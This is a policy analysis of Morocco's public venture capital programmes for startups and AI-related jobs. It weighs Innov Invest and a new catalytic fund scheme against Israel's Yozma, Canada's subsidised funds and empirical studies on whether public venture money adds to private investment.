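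The 4,000 jobs equal 8% of the 50,000 AI-related jobs that the government wants by 2030. Innov Invest spent about 147,500 dirhams per job, if the 590 million covers all of its spending. At that rate, 2 billion dirhams would produce around 13,600 jobs, or 27% of the target. Only some of those would be AI-related. If a quarter were, the startup funds would supply about 3,400 AI jobs, or 7% of the target.

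Even 7% may be too high for 2030, because the funds could still be making investments then. The 4,000 is also a gross figure, which includes people who would have worked elsewhere or been hired by the same companies without public money. According to the appraisal, the Bank could not measure net job creation within a single project.

### What Yozma did in Israel

Yozma, Israel's widely copied 1993 programme, had $100 million of public money. It put $80 million into ten new venture funds and invested $20 million directly in companies. In a typical fund, the state contributed $8 million, or 40%, and private partners $12 million. Every fund needed an established foreign investor and an Israeli financial institution, so that Israelis could learn venture investing from experienced investors.

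The partners had five years to buy out the state at cost plus interest. If a state share that cost $8 million was worth $16 million after five years, the partners would pay about $10.2 million for it, assuming 5% interest, and gain about $5.8 million. If it was worth only $6 million, they would leave it with the state, which would bear the loss on that share. The partners would still bear the loss on their own share.

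Partners in eight of the ten funds used the option. Israel privatised Yozma's own operation in the late 1990s, when the country's venture industry could already raise money without it.

The programme started at a very good time. Hundreds of thousands of people were arriving in Israel from the former Soviet Union, many of them engineers and scientists. Military research and state grants for industrial research had already produced technology companies, which lacked money and management more than inventions. Israeli firms were also listing on the Nasdaq, and the technology boom of the 1990s made it easier for the funds to sell their shares. A programme with the same rules that made its first investments in 1999 would have faced the market crash soon afterwards.

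Because all this happened together, it is impossible to say how much of the success was due to Yozma. The same is true of the World Bank's example, India. The appraisal credits four venture funds, supported by a $45 million loan in the 1990s, with launching the country's venture market, but India was also opening its economy at the time and its software industry was growing quickly.

Like Yozma, Morocco has chosen mostly foreign managers and told them to build local teams, which could pass on skills in a similar way. But Morocco has few of Yozma's other advantages. Its engineers tend to leave, and its startups have few buyers. The Dutch development bank FMO describes exits as generally harder in emerging markets, especially in Africa, where stock exchanges are small. Funds there often have to sell to other investors at lower prices.

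FMO also thinks these markets are less likely to produce a few companies with enormous returns. That weakens the case for copying Yozma's option exactly. An option to buy the state's share cheaply is worth far less when a good result is a doubling than when a fund might multiply its money by ten. Morocco's choice of loss cover may therefore suit its market better than Israel's history suggests.

### Whether public money adds to private money

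*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015), by James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann, compared venture-backed companies in 25 countries according to whether their investors were private, public or both. Companies with both kinds of investor raised more money than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with public investors alone. Markets with more public venture capital also had more venture-backed companies and more money per company, which suggests that public funds did not merely take deals from private ones.

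Companies with mixed backing were also more likely to go public or be sold, largely because they had raised more money. But public funds may have invested in the companies that private investors already liked best, and this kind of comparison can't fully rule that out.

Canada's results were much worse. From the 1980s, its federal and provincial governments gave tax credits to individuals who bought shares in venture funds sponsored by labour unions. In *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006), Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh compared investment across provinces and over time, and concluded that these funds had displaced so much other venture capital that Canada may have ended up with less venture capital overall.

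With a hypothetical tax credit of 30%, an investor who buys $100 of fund shares pays only $70, and so breaks even when the fund returns $70. Because its investors accept lower returns, the fund can pay more for startups than an unsubsidised rival. The rival then loses deals or overpays for them, its returns fall, and its investors go elsewhere.

These two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because they looked at different arrangements. In the first, public and private investors backed the same companies. In Canada, subsidised funds competed against unsubsidised ones. Morocco's startup funds would involve both arrangements. Private investors can join them, but a Moroccan venture fund outside the nine would have to bid against managers whose investors are covered against losses.

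The most extensive recent evidence, from *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (Andonov, Li and Smeets, 2025), is less encouraging than the first study but less alarming than the second. The paper covers 344 government-backed development institutions in 57 economies and the 33,106 venture deals they helped finance between 1995 and 2021. These institutions take part in about one venture deal in six, usually as investors in a fund.

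Andonov and colleagues matched companies that received development money with similar ones that had only conventional investors, then compared how each group changed after the investment. Both groups grew financially at about the same rate. Public institutions did not seem to pick worse companies, but their money did not make the companies more innovative.

Development money was also poor at attracting private money afterwards, even though an anchor investor is supposed to attract it. Companies that received development money later raised more from other development institutions and less from conventional venture investors. In developing countries, their total follow-on finance was no lower, but private investors seem to have supplied less of it.

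Andonov and colleagues acknowledge that investors choose companies for reasons that no database records, and that matching can't correct for those. The results are also averages across very different programmes, some of them in rich countries with plenty of private capital. The study is still a good reason to doubt that a public commitment will automatically attract private investors.

### What this implies for the Moroccan design

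Yozma and Innov Invest both let private managers choose the companies, and the case for doing so is fairly strong. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese venture and private equity firms to rate invented profiles of potential investors. The firms knew their answers would help match them with real investors. The average firm disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. The main reason seemed to be political interference. China's state is unusually powerful, so the findings may not fully apply elsewhere, but good managers in any country can raise money from other sources.

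Andonov and colleagues found that development institutions did better at reaching young and high-tech companies when they invested directly. But only a few have the staff to do so, and those few are probably the most capable. So it would be risky for Tamwilcom, which specialises in guarantees, to conclude that it should pick startups itself.

In the same study, venture funds in which development institutions took larger stakes had weaker exits and fewer follow-on investments. This may be partly because weaker funds needed more public money. Either way, Innov Invest's one-third limit on the state's stake looks wise.

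The catalytic scheme has no published equivalent. If its three sponsors together provided 1,250 million dirhams, they would own half of the funds before any foreign development bank joined. A limit on Tamwilcom alone would not cover their combined stake, so the limit should apply to all public investors, Moroccan and foreign.

| Feature | Where the support comes from | In the catalytic scheme |
|---|---|---|
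| Private managers choose companies | Yozma, Innov Invest and the Chinese experiment | Yes |
| Experienced foreign partners | Yozma | Yes, for most of the nine managers |
| Money for later rounds | Failure of Morocco's first funds | Yes, through separate funds for each stage |
| Limit on the public share | Brander and colleagues, Andonov and colleagues | None published |
| Larger share of gains for private investors | Yozma and Innov Invest, though neither isolates its effect | None published |

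The plan to have funds for every stage, from pre-seed to Series A and beyond, directly addresses what went wrong with Dayam and the first Maroc Numeric Fund. It works only if the later funds have money when the earlier funds' companies need it. With nine managers raising capital separately, a pre-seed fund could easily start two years before the Series A fund that should back its companies next. Le360's account of the April 2026 statement describes the stages but gives no timetable for opening them. Requiring each early fund to keep some of its capital for second investments would be a simple precaution. Innov Invest allowed its new venture funds to set aside up to 15% for this. On a fund of 280 million dirhams, that would be 42 million, enough to support a few of its best companies through a delay.
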